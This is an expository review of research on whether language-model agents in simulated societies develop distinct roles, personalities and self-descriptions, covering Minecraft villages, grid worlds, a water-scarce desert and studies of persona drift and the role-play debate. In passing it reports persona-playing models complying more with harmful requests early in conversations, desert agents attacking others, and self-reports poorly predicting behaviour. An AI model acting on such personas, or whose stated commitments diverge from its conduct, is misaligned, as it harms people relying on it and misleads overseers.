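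Much of the result is already visible in this text. The agents' goals lasted, as Altera had requested. The locations in memory correspond to farming, herding, woodcutting and mining, so an agent could find several occupations by going through the list. The two traits probably helped too. An agent that prefers to work alone has a reason to avoid a job that others are doing, and an agent that announces what it is doing helps the others avoid its job.

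The community goal also affected which roles appeared. In two further sets of runs, Altera changed only this goal. When the agents had to create a military society with strong defenses, some became scouts and strategists, roles that appeared in no other village. When they had to create an artistic village with a thriving culture, some became curators and collectors. No prompt contained the word "curator", so the role is emergent in the weak sense, but it is an obvious one for a language model to propose for an artistic village.

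The prompt banned building, but the published list of what agents in each role did includes builders, who crafted fences. Either the model did not always follow the ban, or GPT-4o applied the label to agents with other plans. The second explanation is quite possible, since one agent labeled a gatherer had the subgoal of collecting materials for "building and upgrading structures".

The comparison with agents that lacked the social module is the best argument that neighbors influenced the roles agents took. The prompt does not tell agents to do what others are not doing. If thirty copies of a model receive the same goal and map, one would expect them to settle on the same sensible job, such as securing food, and the agents without the module did tend to have the same role. An agent that also learns that several others are already farming has more reason to mine. This would explain the variety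 of roles well and make the division of labor emergent in the strong sense.

The lack of persistence is harder to interpret because Altera published only one version of the prompt and describes no separate one for the agents without the module. These agents probably received the same prompt with the summary of other people left empty, since they also generated social goals, from which GPT-4o inferred their roles. If they had the same instruction to keep their subgoals, the instruction alone was not enough to produce lasting roles. But if Altera used a different prompt, or if removing the module also removed the line with the current subgoal, the agents may have changed roles because nothing told them what they had been doing.

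Even under the same prompt, an agent could follow the instruction to keep unfinished goals and still change roles all the time if its goals were small. It would finish "Gather ten logs" within a minute and have to choose something else, but it would never finish "Ensure a stable food supply." Perhaps information about the neighbors led agents to choose broad responsibilities instead of small errands, and the instruction then kept them on those goals. The records of the subgoals could settle this, because they would show how often an agent dropped a goal before finishing it.

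The agents without the module also lived among 29 others, so the experiment compares agents that had summaries of their neighbors with agents that did not. A further test would give a solitary agent an invented summary in which Ana farms and Ben mines. If the agent became a guard and stayed one, the roles would depend on a line of text about other people, whether or not those people existed.

Altera acknowledges a more general limit. Because the models learned from existing human knowledge, the agents "cannot simulate *de novo* emergence of societal innovations and infrastructures". Altera's examples are democratic systems, currencies and systems of communication. The same reasoning applies to occupations. The agents did not invent jobs such as blacksmith, so the experiment can show at most how thirty agents came to distribute familiar jobs among themselves.

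### Identical agents do not always specialize

Other studies suggest that the setting strongly influences whether identical agents develop roles. *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026) reports a stable division of labor even when all agents had symmetric skills. Its measure of how fixed the division had become rose quickly and leveled off at 0.972. When the agents' skills complemented one another, the measure rose faster and reached 0.985, so starting with different skills sped up the division of labor but made little difference to the outcome. Removing parts of the architecture did not prevent the division, in contrast to the result in Minecraft.

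In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026), self-organizing agents invented a new specialization for each task instead of keeping fixed roles. Groups of eight agents used 5,006 different role names, and groups of 64 used 5,010, more than half of which occurred only once. Altera's villagers, by contrast, had one community goal throughout and were shown their previous subgoal every few seconds, so agents may need a lasting task to keep a role.

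Copies of one model may not come to differ much through conversation alone. In *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, El Kandoussi (2026) put agents in a group chat to plan projects such as a food delivery app. The system prompt gave each agent only its own nickname and those of the others. Two other models then coded every message for behaviors such as leading and agreeing, which produced a behavioral profile for each agent. Two profiles have the maximum similarity of 1 when both agents show the behaviors in the same proportions. The average similarity was 0.85 in groups of eight copies of Llama 3.3 70B and 0.56 in groups of different models.

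Here the differences between agents came mostly from differences between models, but they also depended on the prompt. When El Kandoussi gave the mixed groups an empty system prompt, the similarity rose to 0.89, so agents running on different models behaved about as uniformly as copies of one model. Omitting only the list of other agents had no effect, and omitting only the agent's own nickname had a smaller effect that could be due to chance.

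When El Kandoussi ran the agents one at a time, only 4.2% of their messages showed any of the coded behaviors, compared with 64.3% in the mixed groups. El Kandoussi concludes that the behavioral profiles come from interaction and are not defaults of the models. But an agent with no one to talk to can hardly agree with anyone or take the lead, so those behaviors would disappear whatever the models' defaults were. An agent can give technical detail when alone, and that coded behavior also fell, from 39% to 4%. This drop is more informative, although an agent that nobody questions also has less reason to go into detail. A good solo comparison needs a measure on which a solitary agent could score as high as a social one.

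### Ten agents in an empty field

In *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality Through Social Interactions*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024) used a personality questionnaire, which a solitary agent can also fill in. Their agents had no task or community goal and could only walk and talk. Ten agents started at random positions on a 50-by-50 grid whose edges wrapped around. All ran on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, at a temperature of 0.7, for 100 steps.

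In each step, the model first wrote a message on behalf of each agent, which the software delivered to every other agent within five squares. An agent with no one in range received the words "No Messages". The model then wrote each agent a new memory, summarizing its situation based on its previous memory and the messages it had just received. The next step's prompts included this summary along with any errors in it, and details the model left out were lost. Finally, the model chose whether each agent would move one square or "stay".

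Much of what the agents said was not true. The field contained no objects, but a message at step 4 mentioned a nearby cave system, and by step 19 messages also mentioned a hill with a unique shape. The printed examples attribute the cave message to agent 2, but it begins by introducing its sender as agent 4. This may be a labeling error, or the model may have confused the agent with a neighbor. Takata and colleagues call the invented details hallucinations and traced how they spread. One group of agents talked about the cave and the hill, while another talked about trees and a treasure.

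Hashtags spread in a similar way. At step 1, agent 0 used "#agent0", "#cooperation" and "#competition". Its neighbor, agent 1, picked them up through interaction, and so did agent 8 when it joined them later. The group used them until step 34. Takata and colleagues interpret this as the formation of a social norm. A more cautious description is that the model tends to reuse wording from its prompt, and the software had put agent 0's wording into its neighbors' prompts.

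Takata and colleagues' preprint includes the memories of agent 0, which show how an agent with no personality or goal can acquire something like a role. At step 1, its memory contained a greeting from agent 1 and a note that it had no specific goal. At step 10, agent 0 wrote to the others about finding a "hidden treasure or secret", and at step 16 it wrote that the surrounding trees formed a pattern, almost like a map. By step 100, its memory described an alliance of ten agents searching for the treasure, in which agent 0 suggested leading the investigation of the trees and agent 2 was responsible for a small design near the center of the field.

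No experimenter had written any of this, but it's hard to say how much of it came from the other agents. The treasure and the trees first appeared in agent 0's own messages, and its summary could have carried them forward for ninety steps without input from the others. The alliance and the division of the work are more likely to have come from other agents, because they involve those agents by name. But the model may have been continuing a familiar kind of adventure story there too, with the neighbors supplying names and encouragement.

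### Personality types before and after

Takata and colleagues measured personality with the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a questionnaire of 93 two-choice questions. It sorts people into sixteen types using four pairs of traits: extraversion or introversion (E/I), sensing or intuition (S/N), thinking or feeling (T/F), and judging or perceiving (J/P). The researchers put the questions into the prompt they normally used to request a move, so that the model had the agent's memory and position when it answered.

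At the start, nine agents were INFJ and one was INTJ. After 100 steps, four were ISTJ, three were ENTJ, and the other three were ESFJ, ESTJ and ISFJ. Takata and colleagues describe ENTJ as a commander type and ISTJ as modest, practical and loyal. They suggest that the agents may have taken on the roles of leaders and followers.

The personality types make the differences between agents look larger than they are. At the start, the agents' scores on three of the four scales were close to 50%, where a small change in the answers produces a different letter. If a scale had 23 questions, an agent with 12 extraverted answers and 11 introverted ones could become an introvert by switching one answer. Only one agent was an INTJ at the start, although its prompt differed from the others only in name and position.

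On the other hand, eight of the ten agents gave identical answers to all 93 questions at the start. Random variation that small could not have produced five types at the end, so the changed prompts must have made a difference. By then each prompt contained a different memory, which may have mentioned a treasure. This leaves open whether those memories had to come from a community.

### The same field without messages

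Takata and colleagues varied how far messages traveled, from 0 to 25 squares, with ten runs at each distance. At a distance of 0, the agents still wrote messages, summaries and moves, but none of the messages arrived. This is a fairly good control because these agents made as many model calls as the others and had their own summaries to build on, though they had less text to read.

Messages affected how the agents moved. Agents that could receive them often stayed where they were, which makes sense in the middle of a conversation, while agents that could not receive them rarely stayed. But most of the movement came from the model prior. At every distance, the agents tended to drift toward the upper right because the model was much more likely to produce "x+1" and "y+1" than "x−1" and "y−1".

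The results for personality were mixed. The agents developed more personality types when they received messages than when they did not, which supports the claim in the study's title. But Takata and colleagues report no statistical test of this difference, and a single agent with an unusual result is enough to add a type to the count. ENTJ was the most common type at every distance, including 0, where agents received no messages. Nearly every agent had started as INFJ, so rereading their own summaries for a hundred steps was apparently enough to change many agents' types without any interaction.

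The single run described in detail fits this picture. Agents 3 and 7 rarely stayed in one place, and Takata and colleagues appear to count them as agents that had never been in a group. Both ended as ENTJ, as did only one of the eight agents that had been in a group, even briefly (agent 8). If this model becomes ENTJ when an agent is alone with its summaries, the other types may reflect the influence of other agents. This is only a guess from ten agents, though. Randomly shuffling the ten final types would assign ENTJ to both agents 3 and 7 about one time in fifteen.

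Takata and colleagues argue that the agents' personalities diverged through interaction rather than sensitivity to initial conditions, in which tiny differences grow into large ones. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations, and both may be true, since messages between agents are one way a tiny difference can grow. Starting many runs from the same positions, as Alisch and colleagues did with their world of fifty agents, would help by showing whether agent 3 became ENTJ nearly every time.

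### A bar, a library and one considerate agent

A larger study by the same researchers, *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2025), placed twenty agents with empty memories around a bar in the middle of a grid. All ran on GPT-4o for 1,000 steps. The setting comes from a game theory puzzle in which everyone wants to go to a bar, but nobody enjoys it when more than 60% of the population is there. The prompt described the bar to agents inside it as comfortable when fewer than twelve were present and uncomfortable otherwise. It did not instruct agents to enter.

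Most agents went in anyway, and attendance settled slightly above the threshold. In the run that the study describes most closely, one agent, agent 18, left when the bar filled up and announced that it was moving "to create more space". Takata and colleagues call this an altruistic role that emerged spontaneously from the agents' interactions. *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* cites the study as showing that roles can differentiate spontaneously.

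The evidence for this role is thin. Agents often left the bar when it was crowded. Over ten runs, those inside chose to stay 76.5% of the time when it was comfortable but only 42.4% when it was crowded. The prompt had described the crowding as uncomfortable, and a polite model might well describe leaving as a favor to others. Agent 18 was unusual in doing this consistently, but among twenty agents over 1,000 steps, one will inevitably be the most considerate. Once the model had written a considerate motive into the agent's memory, that memory would make the agent more likely to act the same way again.

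Most of the agents' messages depended on the situation. Agents invited others along on the way to the bar, talked about waiting while outside it, and expressed excitement once inside. The same agent produced all three kinds of message at different times. As in the earlier study, the agents' memories remained more distinct than their messages did. Toward the end, hashtags such as "#collaboration" and "#positivity" spread from one group to the rest. The prompt limited messages to 280 characters, the length of a post on Twitter, which may have led the model to use hashtags.

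Takata and colleagues ran an informative comparison concerning the model prior, in which they replaced the word "bar" with "library" and kept everything else the same. In the bar version, agents gathered in groups outside before entering, and "together" was one of the most prominent words in their messages. In the library version, they walked to the library one by one, and "together" was much less prominent. The researchers attribute this to what the model had learned about bars and libraries in pretraining, which seems right. If changing one noun can affect the agents' behavior this much, much of their social behavior was in the model before they met.

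The study also states that individuality "arises from inter-agent communication itself". Unlike the 2024 study, it reports no condition in which the agents could not communicate. The bar experiment is larger and uses a much better model, but it provides weaker evidence about where individuality comes from.

### Clones with and without conversation partners

Zheng and colleagues, who cite the 2024 study, included the controls it lacked in their experiment with groups of eight Qwen clones. The clones that talked to one another changed much more on the personality questionnaire than the idle clones, but only slightly more than the clones that reasoned alone. The clones were not quite identical at the start, because the two halves of each group had received different briefing notes.

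Another version of the experiment had no briefing notes, so the clones started in exactly the same state. They talked in two separate groups of four. Compared with those of clones that had neither notes nor partners, their questionnaire answers moved 1.23 points further in one budget scenario (p = 0.018) and 0.38 points further in the other (p = 0.61). This comparison includes only five runs with partners and three without. It also lacks a control in which clones without notes wrote and reread a similar amount of text alone, so the difference in the first scenario may partly reflect the extra text that the talking clones had produced and reread.

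Zheng and colleagues dealt more thoroughly with noise in the questionnaire than Takata and colleagues had. They took the saved clones from the version with briefing notes and gave them the questionnaire again at temperature zero. The idle clones' scores did not change between the beginning and the end, while the scores of those that had talked changed by 1.23 and 1.09 points in the two scenarios. The change in the talking clones was therefore not just questionnaire noise, though they might have produced some of it alone.

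But the clones' scores could change without the clones becoming different from one another, because all eight could shift by the same amount in the same direction. Some of the change was shared in the first scenario, where extraversion and neuroticism scores rose in all eight runs relative to the idle clones. This shared rise suggests that discussing a community budget affects any copy of the model in a similar way, and it does not support the idea that each clone develops its own personality.

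The clones' wording shows more clearly which clones diverged from which. Every five rounds, Zheng and colleagues had the clones state their beliefs about the budget, then measured how much more vocabulary each clone shared with its own circle than with the other. Among the clones without briefing notes, this difference grew from 0.027 to 0.109 between rounds 5 and 30 in the first scenario, and from 0.019 to 0.061 in the second. Among the clones that reasoned alone, it stayed flat in the first scenario and shrank in the second. When all eight clones could talk to one another, it stayed at zero.

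Zheng and colleagues caution that part of this is shared conversational vocabulary, but it is still the clearest effect of interaction in their comparison with solitary clones. It resembles what happened in the field where one group of agents talked about a cave and another about a treasure. In both experiments, the agents grew more like the ones they talked to, and the differences that conversation produced were mostly between groups.

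## Profiles that agents revise themselves, and whether their conduct matches

In the experiments with identical agents, researchers had to infer each agent's role or personality from its subgoals, its messages or a questionnaire. A more direct approach is to give each agent a written profile of itself, let the agent edit it, and save every version. Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) did this in *MICROVERSE* with 25 agents in a simulated desert, all running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

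### Two copies of every profile

The desert is a grid of 50 by 50 cells, and an agent can see only two cells in each direction. In each tick, or turn, an agent takes one of eight actions, such as moving, drinking, talking, trading or attacking a neighbor. It loses water every tick and dies permanently when it runs out. A machine in the middle of the grid produces about 37 units of water a tick. Ng and colleagues ran three versions, in which each agent lost 1, 2 or 3 units a tick, so the group needed at least 25, 50 or 75 units a tick.

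The researchers wrote a profile for each agent with a backstory, values, moral boundaries, a personality and goals. The characters range from deeply helpful to ruthless. Sela is a teacher who will not let a child go thirsty for her own comfort. Hale is a water trader, "constitutionally allergic to charity", whose only moral boundary is not to seize by force what he can sell. Mire has no moral boundaries.

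The software keeps two copies of this profile: an original that never changes and a current copy that the agent can edit only during reflection. As in Smallville, reflection begins when the importance scores of new memories add up to a set threshold. The software then shows the model both copies and a selection of the agent's most important memories, and the model decides whether to revise the current copy. Both copies also appear in the prompt at every ordinary turn, so the model can read a new boundary whenever it chooses an action. But the software doesn't enforce boundaries, so an agent can still attack after adding a boundary against violence.

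The software also saves a snapshot of each agent's current profile at fixed intervals, whether or not the agent has just edited it. Without these snapshots, the only records would come from agents that had chosen to revise, and profiles would seem to change much more than they do. In one 40-tick run, five agents each revised their profile once, so a log of revisions would contain five entries, all showing a change. The snapshots from that run provide 148 records, most of which show no change.

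### What the agents added

In a pilot study, Ng and colleagues ran the desert nine times, three times at each water cost, for up to 300 ticks. They read through the results and counted 111 boundaries that agents had added to their profiles. The largest group, 27 (24%), concerned self-deception. Sela wrote, "I will not lie to myself about why I am afraid." Seraveth, an exiled negotiator, added "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy", and Drusa, a cult leader, resolved not to use spiritual language to mask a will to power.

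The agents did not copy the phrase "self-deception" from their prompts, which never use it, but some of these lines stay close to what the experimenters had written about the characters. One of Seraveth's original values is "Trust no one fully, least of all myself." Drusa's only original boundary was not to lie about the faith itself, "only about what it costs". A model extending either profile could easily arrive at the theme of self-deception. Sela's profile contains nothing comparable.

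The scaffold probably contributed too. Agents scored their own memories from 1 to 10 using a rubric in the prompt, which reserved a 9 for events such as "coming to the edge of a core boundary" and a 10 for betraying or upholding a central value. High scores trigger reflection, and the model then reads the high-scoring memories, so it will tend to reflect on the agent's principles even if the agent spent nearly all its time walking through sand.

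The count of 27 is provisional because it comes from a single reading after the fact, with no independent second coder. For another analysis, Ng and colleagues sorted the boundaries with a keyword classifier, and two examples show how much the coding matters. The classifier's published rules would label Sela's promise not to lie to herself a rejection of commitment, because it contains the word "myself", unless someone corrected the label by hand. In one pilot run, the seven ruthless agents gained nine boundaries overall, but the net gain in boundaries that protect other agents was one after the researchers merged close paraphrases and applied the classifier.

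That last number matters because Ng and colleagues hypothesized that post-training would lead ruthless agents to add kind boundaries more often than helpful agents would add cruel ones. The profile's format favors this result even without any effect from post-training. Every original boundary begins with "I will not", and it's easier to think of decent ways to finish that sentence than cruel ones. The 25 profiles also had only 32 boundaries in total, so the agents had few to remove and could add as many as they liked.

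A second study varied the reflection threshold, with one 40-tick run at each of three settings.

| Reflection threshold | Agents that revised their profile (of 25) | Mean tick of first revision | Agents alive at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 5 | 18.6 | 12 |
| 80 | 2 | 27.0 | 17 |
| 150 | 1 | 35.0 | 10 |

Only 8 of the 75 agents revised anything. The trend is expected, since a higher threshold gives agents fewer chances to reflect in 40 ticks. The mean at a threshold of 150 comes from a single agent, which must have recorded memories worth more than four points a tick to reach the threshold. A high threshold therefore selects for agents that record many important memories. The ruthless agents gained two boundaries protecting others at a threshold of 40, two at 80 and none at 150, which is too few to show whether the threshold affects what agents write.

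The fixed snapshots worked consistently only in this second study. The pilot often failed to save them, so the evidence on self-deception comes mainly from times when agents chose to revise their profiles.

### Hale's confession and the agents that died early

Hale began all nine pilot runs with the same profile. In six he died before he could reflect, but in one he lived long enough to revise his profile five times. He wrote that he had failed his boundaries "through *reorganization*, not through clear choice". He coined the term "search-theater" for appearing to search without searching effectively, and his final profile described him as "capable of self-deception".

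Hale's apparent admission of his failings may stem partly from the difficulty of trading in this world. He completed no trade in that run. Two agents must stand on adjacent cells and submit exactly matching terms in the same tick, and any message they send to arrange this takes a tick to arrive. A trader who wants to control the price of water may therefore plan and wander for a long time without selling any, leaving notes full of intentions with no results. When the model compared Hale's notes with his profile, it may have attributed this gap to his character, though the trading rules were partly the cause. Seraveth's line about inaction and strategy could have the same origin. Ng and colleagues could test this by making trades easier.

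Because of the six early deaths, Hale's self-examination also appears only in a run where he found enough water. Across the first run at each water cost, three of the 75 agents survived to the end, all at the lowest cost. At that cost, the machine produced more water than the group's basic needs, and a simple program with perfect navigation survived all 300 ticks. Many agents probably died because they couldn't find their way to water, and the revisions come disproportionately from those that could.

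Survival also differed between characters. Mire lived to the end of four of the nine pilot runs, compared with about 5% for the helpful agents. Ng and colleagues rightly don't conclude that ruthlessness helps agents survive, since Mire is one character with its own location and sequence of actions. But Mire began with no boundaries, so it could only gain them. If such characters happen to live longest, the count of added boundaries will rise even if scarcity has no moral effect on any agent.

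### Scarcity, the prompt or post-training

Ng and colleagues leave open three explanations for why a ruthless character would acquire scruples. Hardship may have changed what the agent writes about itself, the prompt may have encouraged a story of change, or the helpful assistant persona produced by post-training may have influenced how the model played the role.

The pilot offers little evidence that hardship leads agents to change their boundaries. In the first run at each cost, nine agents changed theirs when water was cheapest, and four did at each of the harsher settings. But agents lived longer when water was cheap, which gave them more chances to reflect. Every agent was also told in its prompt that there was less water than people needed, so none of the versions removed the idea of scarcity. Ng and colleagues plan a version with plentiful water, which would be a better comparison.

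The prompt both encourages and discourages revision. It tells agents that they "may come to see things differently", shows their original and current profiles side by side, and ends by inviting them to "become whoever you become". But the reflection message adds that most reflections change nothing and that this is expected, which may be one reason so few agents revised. It also permits a revision only if experiences have "genuinely changed" the agent. An agent that revises anything has therefore accepted that its experiences genuinely changed it, so it's unsurprising that the new text reads like a report of genuine change. Hiding the original profile during reflection would show how much comparing the two profiles affects revisions.

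To test the post-training explanation, Ng and colleagues need a control in which agents live in the same desert with no assigned persona. If those agents also promised not to deceive themselves, the personas would not be needed to explain such lines. The agents would still have both the training and the prompt, so this control couldn't separate the effects of training from those of the prompt. Ng and colleagues therefore also call for changing the prompt and testing other models.

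None of the planned comparisons removes the other agents. Ng and colleagues plan to check whether new boundaries spread between agents that have been in contact, but neighbors may also write similar things because they are stuck in the same dry corner. A solitary version would put each character alone on the grid for the same number of ticks, with the machine's output reduced so that water was just as hard to get. Hale's case suggests that an agent can reach such conclusions without a successful exchange, but it doesn't show that he could have reached them alone, since other agents may have talked to him or ignored him.

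### Whether agents act on what they state

MicroVerse measures stated identity, which Ng and colleagues separate from behavior and from the model's underlying preferences. If Hale added the boundary "I will not overcharge the thirsty," it would be part of his stated identity. Lowering his prices afterward would be behavior. If the model favored fair prices whatever character it played, that would be an underlying preference. Any of these could change without the others. The software logged every action, but Ng and colleagues report no comparison between an agent's new boundaries and what it did next.

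Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, compared statements with actions in the Trust Game. One player receives $10 and sends any part of it to a partner. The amount triples on the way, and the partner decides how much to return, so the sum sent measures trust. The researchers first had a model predict how an attribute such as age or openness would affect this sum. The model then played 50 personas. For each attribute, they compared the predicted ranking of the groups by sum sent with the actual ranking, using a correlation that is 1 when the rankings match and −1 when they are reversed.

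The median correlation over nine attributes ranged from 0 to 0.83, depending on the model and on how the researchers asked the question. All three models ranked the levels of openness perfectly. For age, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored −1 when the question was about trust in general and 1 when it was about dollars sent in the game. These figures are coarse, because an attribute with only two levels can only yield 1 or −1, but a stated belief that reverses with the wording of the question is still a poor guide to how a model will act.

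The beliefs discussed so far were about kinds of people. In another test, an agent forecast its own payments over as many as six rounds with a partner that always returned the same amount. For most combinations of model and partner, the errors grew as the agent forecast further ahead. Szeider's solitary agent had likewise mispredicted its own behavior when it forecast how it would open a later cycle.

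In the part of the study closest to MicroVerse, the role-playing prompt included beliefs, so the model had them in context when it acted. These were either the model's own stated beliefs or versions the researchers had altered. The table gives the correlation between beliefs and behavior.

| Beliefs in the role-playing prompt | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
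| None (compared with the model's stated beliefs) | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| The model's own | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Slightly altered | 0.08 | 0.30 | −0.14 |
| Heavily altered | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Rereading its own beliefs made each Llama model more consistent but made Gemma less consistent. The Llama models followed altered beliefs less closely than their own, while Gemma barely followed its own beliefs or altered ones. If the Llama pattern carries over to MicroVerse, an agent may follow its revised profile best when the profile describes what the model was already inclined to do. Its words and conduct would then match because both came from the model's existing inclinations, not because one guided the other. However, these results come from a single game played by models that are small by current standards.

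Studies with questionnaires have found similar gaps in many more models. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports that models describe their own traits stably, but that these traits do not consistently predict what the models do in tasks. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) built its test scenarios directly from the questionnaire statements and still found that self-reports predicted behavior poorly across 25 models, so the gap is hard to attribute to traits being too general to predict particular acts. Self-reports and behavior may instead have different sources inside the model. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) found that the internal directions that shift a model's self-reports are nearly perpendicular to those that shift its behavior, so shifting one may not change the other.

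Most of this evidence concerns models that answer a question and then do a separate task. An agent in MicroVerse has its self-description in the prompt when it acts, so the description is more likely to influence its conduct.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested whether playing a persona changes what a model internally represents as true. Models played historical characters such as Darwin, who accepted things now known to be false. The study read the models' internal activity with a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell true statements from false ones. A prompt made Llama 3.3 70B give the character's name and history every time, but it barely changed what the model represented as true. Training on 300 in-character answers moved the character's false beliefs only 5% of the way from "false" to "true", and the model defended them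 14% of the time when challenged. A more thorough form of character training moved them 12% of the way and raised the rate of defense to 62%.

The profiles in MicroVerse are prompts, the shallowest of these methods, so editing one is unlikely to change the model's underlying preferences. But Sturgeon and colleagues measured factual beliefs rather than values, and they acknowledge that their probe may track something like plausibility. Prompting also had some internal effect, since the probe rated falsehoods that a character would have believed as less false than comparable ones the character would have rejected.

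### Personas fade in long runs

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) includes a baseline that MicroVerse lacks, in which each model also runs without a persona. Seven models played eight fictional characters, among them the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. The prompts came from fixed lists of either interview questions about the character or ordinary requests, such as one for a shortbread recipe. The models stayed in character less well as the conversations went on, and their scores on a personality test moved away from the character's and toward those of the same model without a persona. This happened even though the full text, including the description of the character, always fitted into the model's input. The decline was faster when the conversation consisted of practical tasks.

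These models had no other agents to influence them and no scarcity to contend with, so the length of the interaction was enough to change their behavior. Early on, the models playing characters were more willing to comply with harmful requests than the same models without a persona. Later they refused more often and came to resemble the models without one. If a ruthless agent becomes more scrupulous over time, its persona may simply be wearing off.

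In MicroVerse, the profile reappears at every turn, which should slow the fading. But agents' ability to edit their profiles could make the fading permanent. If the model's usual polite style leads it to add one kind sentence to Hale's profile during a reflection, the software will show the model that sentence at every later turn, and the next reflection will start from a profile that includes it.

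*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes a likely mechanism, in which the instructions at the start of a conversation have less influence relative to later text as the conversation grows. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) discusses the related idea that, without a human partner, a model's character settles into the mode its training reinforced most.

Models don't always drift toward the helpful assistant, though. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked how assistant-like a model's internal activity remained over conversations of up to 15 turns. The activity stayed within the assistant's range in coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI self-awareness. A MicroVerse reflection, with its talk of an original self and genuine change, resembles the therapy-like and philosophical conversations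 more than coding. *ContextEcho* (2026) also found large differences between models. Of the 23 it tested on long records of coding sessions, some drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Neither a model's family nor its reasoning tier predicted how far it would drift, so results from Claude Haiku 4.5 alone may not apply even to closely related models.

### The argument that it is all role-play

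All this evidence concerns how closely an agent's words match its actions or the model's internal states. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue for a more general conclusion about what is going on when a model produces the word "I". Their reasoning has five steps:

1. A language model continues a text in a way that its training text makes likely.
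2. The prompt describes a character. The likeliest continuation is what someone who fits that description would say, so the model plays the character.
3. The training text is full of characters, mostly human, who talk about their hopes, fears and failings in the first person. The model can therefore produce such talk without having any hopes or fears.
4. The model doesn't commit to one character in advance. Many characters are consistent with the text so far, and each new sentence rules some of them out.
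5. No character is the model's own true voice. The model itself has no beliefs or goals for a character to express or to hide.

They conclude that it is "role-play all the way down". On this account, Hale's confession is a likely continuation of a story about a shrewd trader with a long record of failure. The MicroVerse prompt tells agents they are "not playing a part", but this makes no difference, because a model can also play someone who has been told that.

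The claim that the model doesn't commit to a character rests on an example in which a chatbot playing twenty questions says it has thought of an object. After many questions the user gives up, and the chatbot names one. If the user then regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits all its earlier answers equally well, because it had never chosen one.

Shanahan and colleagues add in a footnote that the chatbot could easily get around this by writing its object down. An agent with a stored profile has done much the same. Generating Hale's reflection again might produce a different confession, but he would still be a water trader with the same history and earlier revisions. The claim therefore fits a bare chatbot better than an agent with memory, because stored text keeps those details fixed.

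They also restrict their argument to models that have had only pretraining. They say it is unclear how later training affects their account, and allow that the line between the model and its characters may start to break down. Claude Haiku 4.5 has had such later training. Shanahan's summary of this work, *Large Language Models*, takes a gradual view, in which extending the models could make it more legitimate to speak literally of their beliefs.

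### What a steady character can do

The best reply to the role-play account can accept nearly all of it. Suppose Hale's profile leads him to sell when he could rob, and does so for hundreds of ticks, so that others can rely on it. The profile then serves some of the functions that a self-conception serves for a person, whether or not the model has goals of its own. Dennett (1992), in *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity*, compares a self to an object's center of gravity, which has a well-defined role in physics even though it is not a particle.

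*AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that language agents have beliefs and desires under a wide range of theories of belief and desire. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, more cautiously attributes "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. Berger and Dung (2026), in *Mask or Mind?*, set out Chalmers's argument from persistence. On this argument, if a model never drops a character and always does what that character would do, calling its behavior role-play predicts nothing that calling it real wouldn't, and the model has made the character real.

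Berger and Dung regard how persistent a character must be as an open question. The evidence on fading suggests that characters described only in a prompt would fail a strict standard. Berger and Dung also point out that any test is difficult, because a good role-player behaves like the character by definition, and even an internal trace of a belief could be the model's representation of what the character believes.

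Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, argue that characters arising between a model and a human user are real. They contrast these characters with Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in a film. Two people guessing what Wilson thinks have nothing to check their guesses against, but a model's character responds, so two people can test the same prediction and correct it in the same way. In Keeling and Street's view, the character plausibly has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it gives the best workable predictions.

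But Keeling and Street add a condition that may count against Hale. In their example, Roberta plays a ruthless queen in a game of Dungeons & Dragons. The queen's behavior can be predicted from her desires, but Roberta's own mind explains it just as well, and also explains what happens when Roberta steps out of the role, so there's no need to count the queen as an additional mind. Keeling and Street hold that a language model has no unified mind that could play its characters the way Roberta plays the queen. But post-training creates a fairly steady assistant, and that assistant might be playing Hale. Keeling and Street note that players' own traits can spill over into their characters, so the queen might share Roberta's sense of humor. Hale is a ruthless trader who takes up honest self-examination, which looks a good deal like spillover from a conscientious assistant.

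Researchers could test whether Hale's revisions guide his conduct without deciding whether he has a mind. MicroVerse can reproduce the state of the world at any tick from the recorded actions and the random seed, so researchers could return to the moment of a revision and run the desert simulation forward many times with each profile, old and new, keeping his memories the same. If Hale searched for water more effectively only with the profile that renounced search-theater, the new text would be guiding what he did.

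## Swapping personas, memories and models between agents

Running the simulation of Hale's desert forward separately with his old and new profiles would show how editing one text affects one agent. Alisch and colleagues ran a coarser test of this kind in another simulated world, swapping whole persona prompts and memories between agents.

### Fifty agents with nothing in particular to do

Their fifty agents share three simulated platforms: a public feed, private messages and group workspaces. Each agent has a fixed persona prompt, taken from a public collection of invented people, and a memory where it can write whatever it chooses. All run on Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, and none is given a task. An agent wakes when a notification arrives, or after 30 minutes without activity, and may then read, post, send a message, add to its memory or stop.

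The researchers ran this world ten times from the same starting point, for about 700 simulated hours in total. The runs differed only because the software draws tokens at random, which also shifts the timing of the agents' turns. In all ten, the agents contacted many others at first and then stayed in touch with only a few. Two agents counted as a lasting pair if they were in contact for at least seven hours in a row. An average run produced about 81 lasting pairs out of a possible 1,225.

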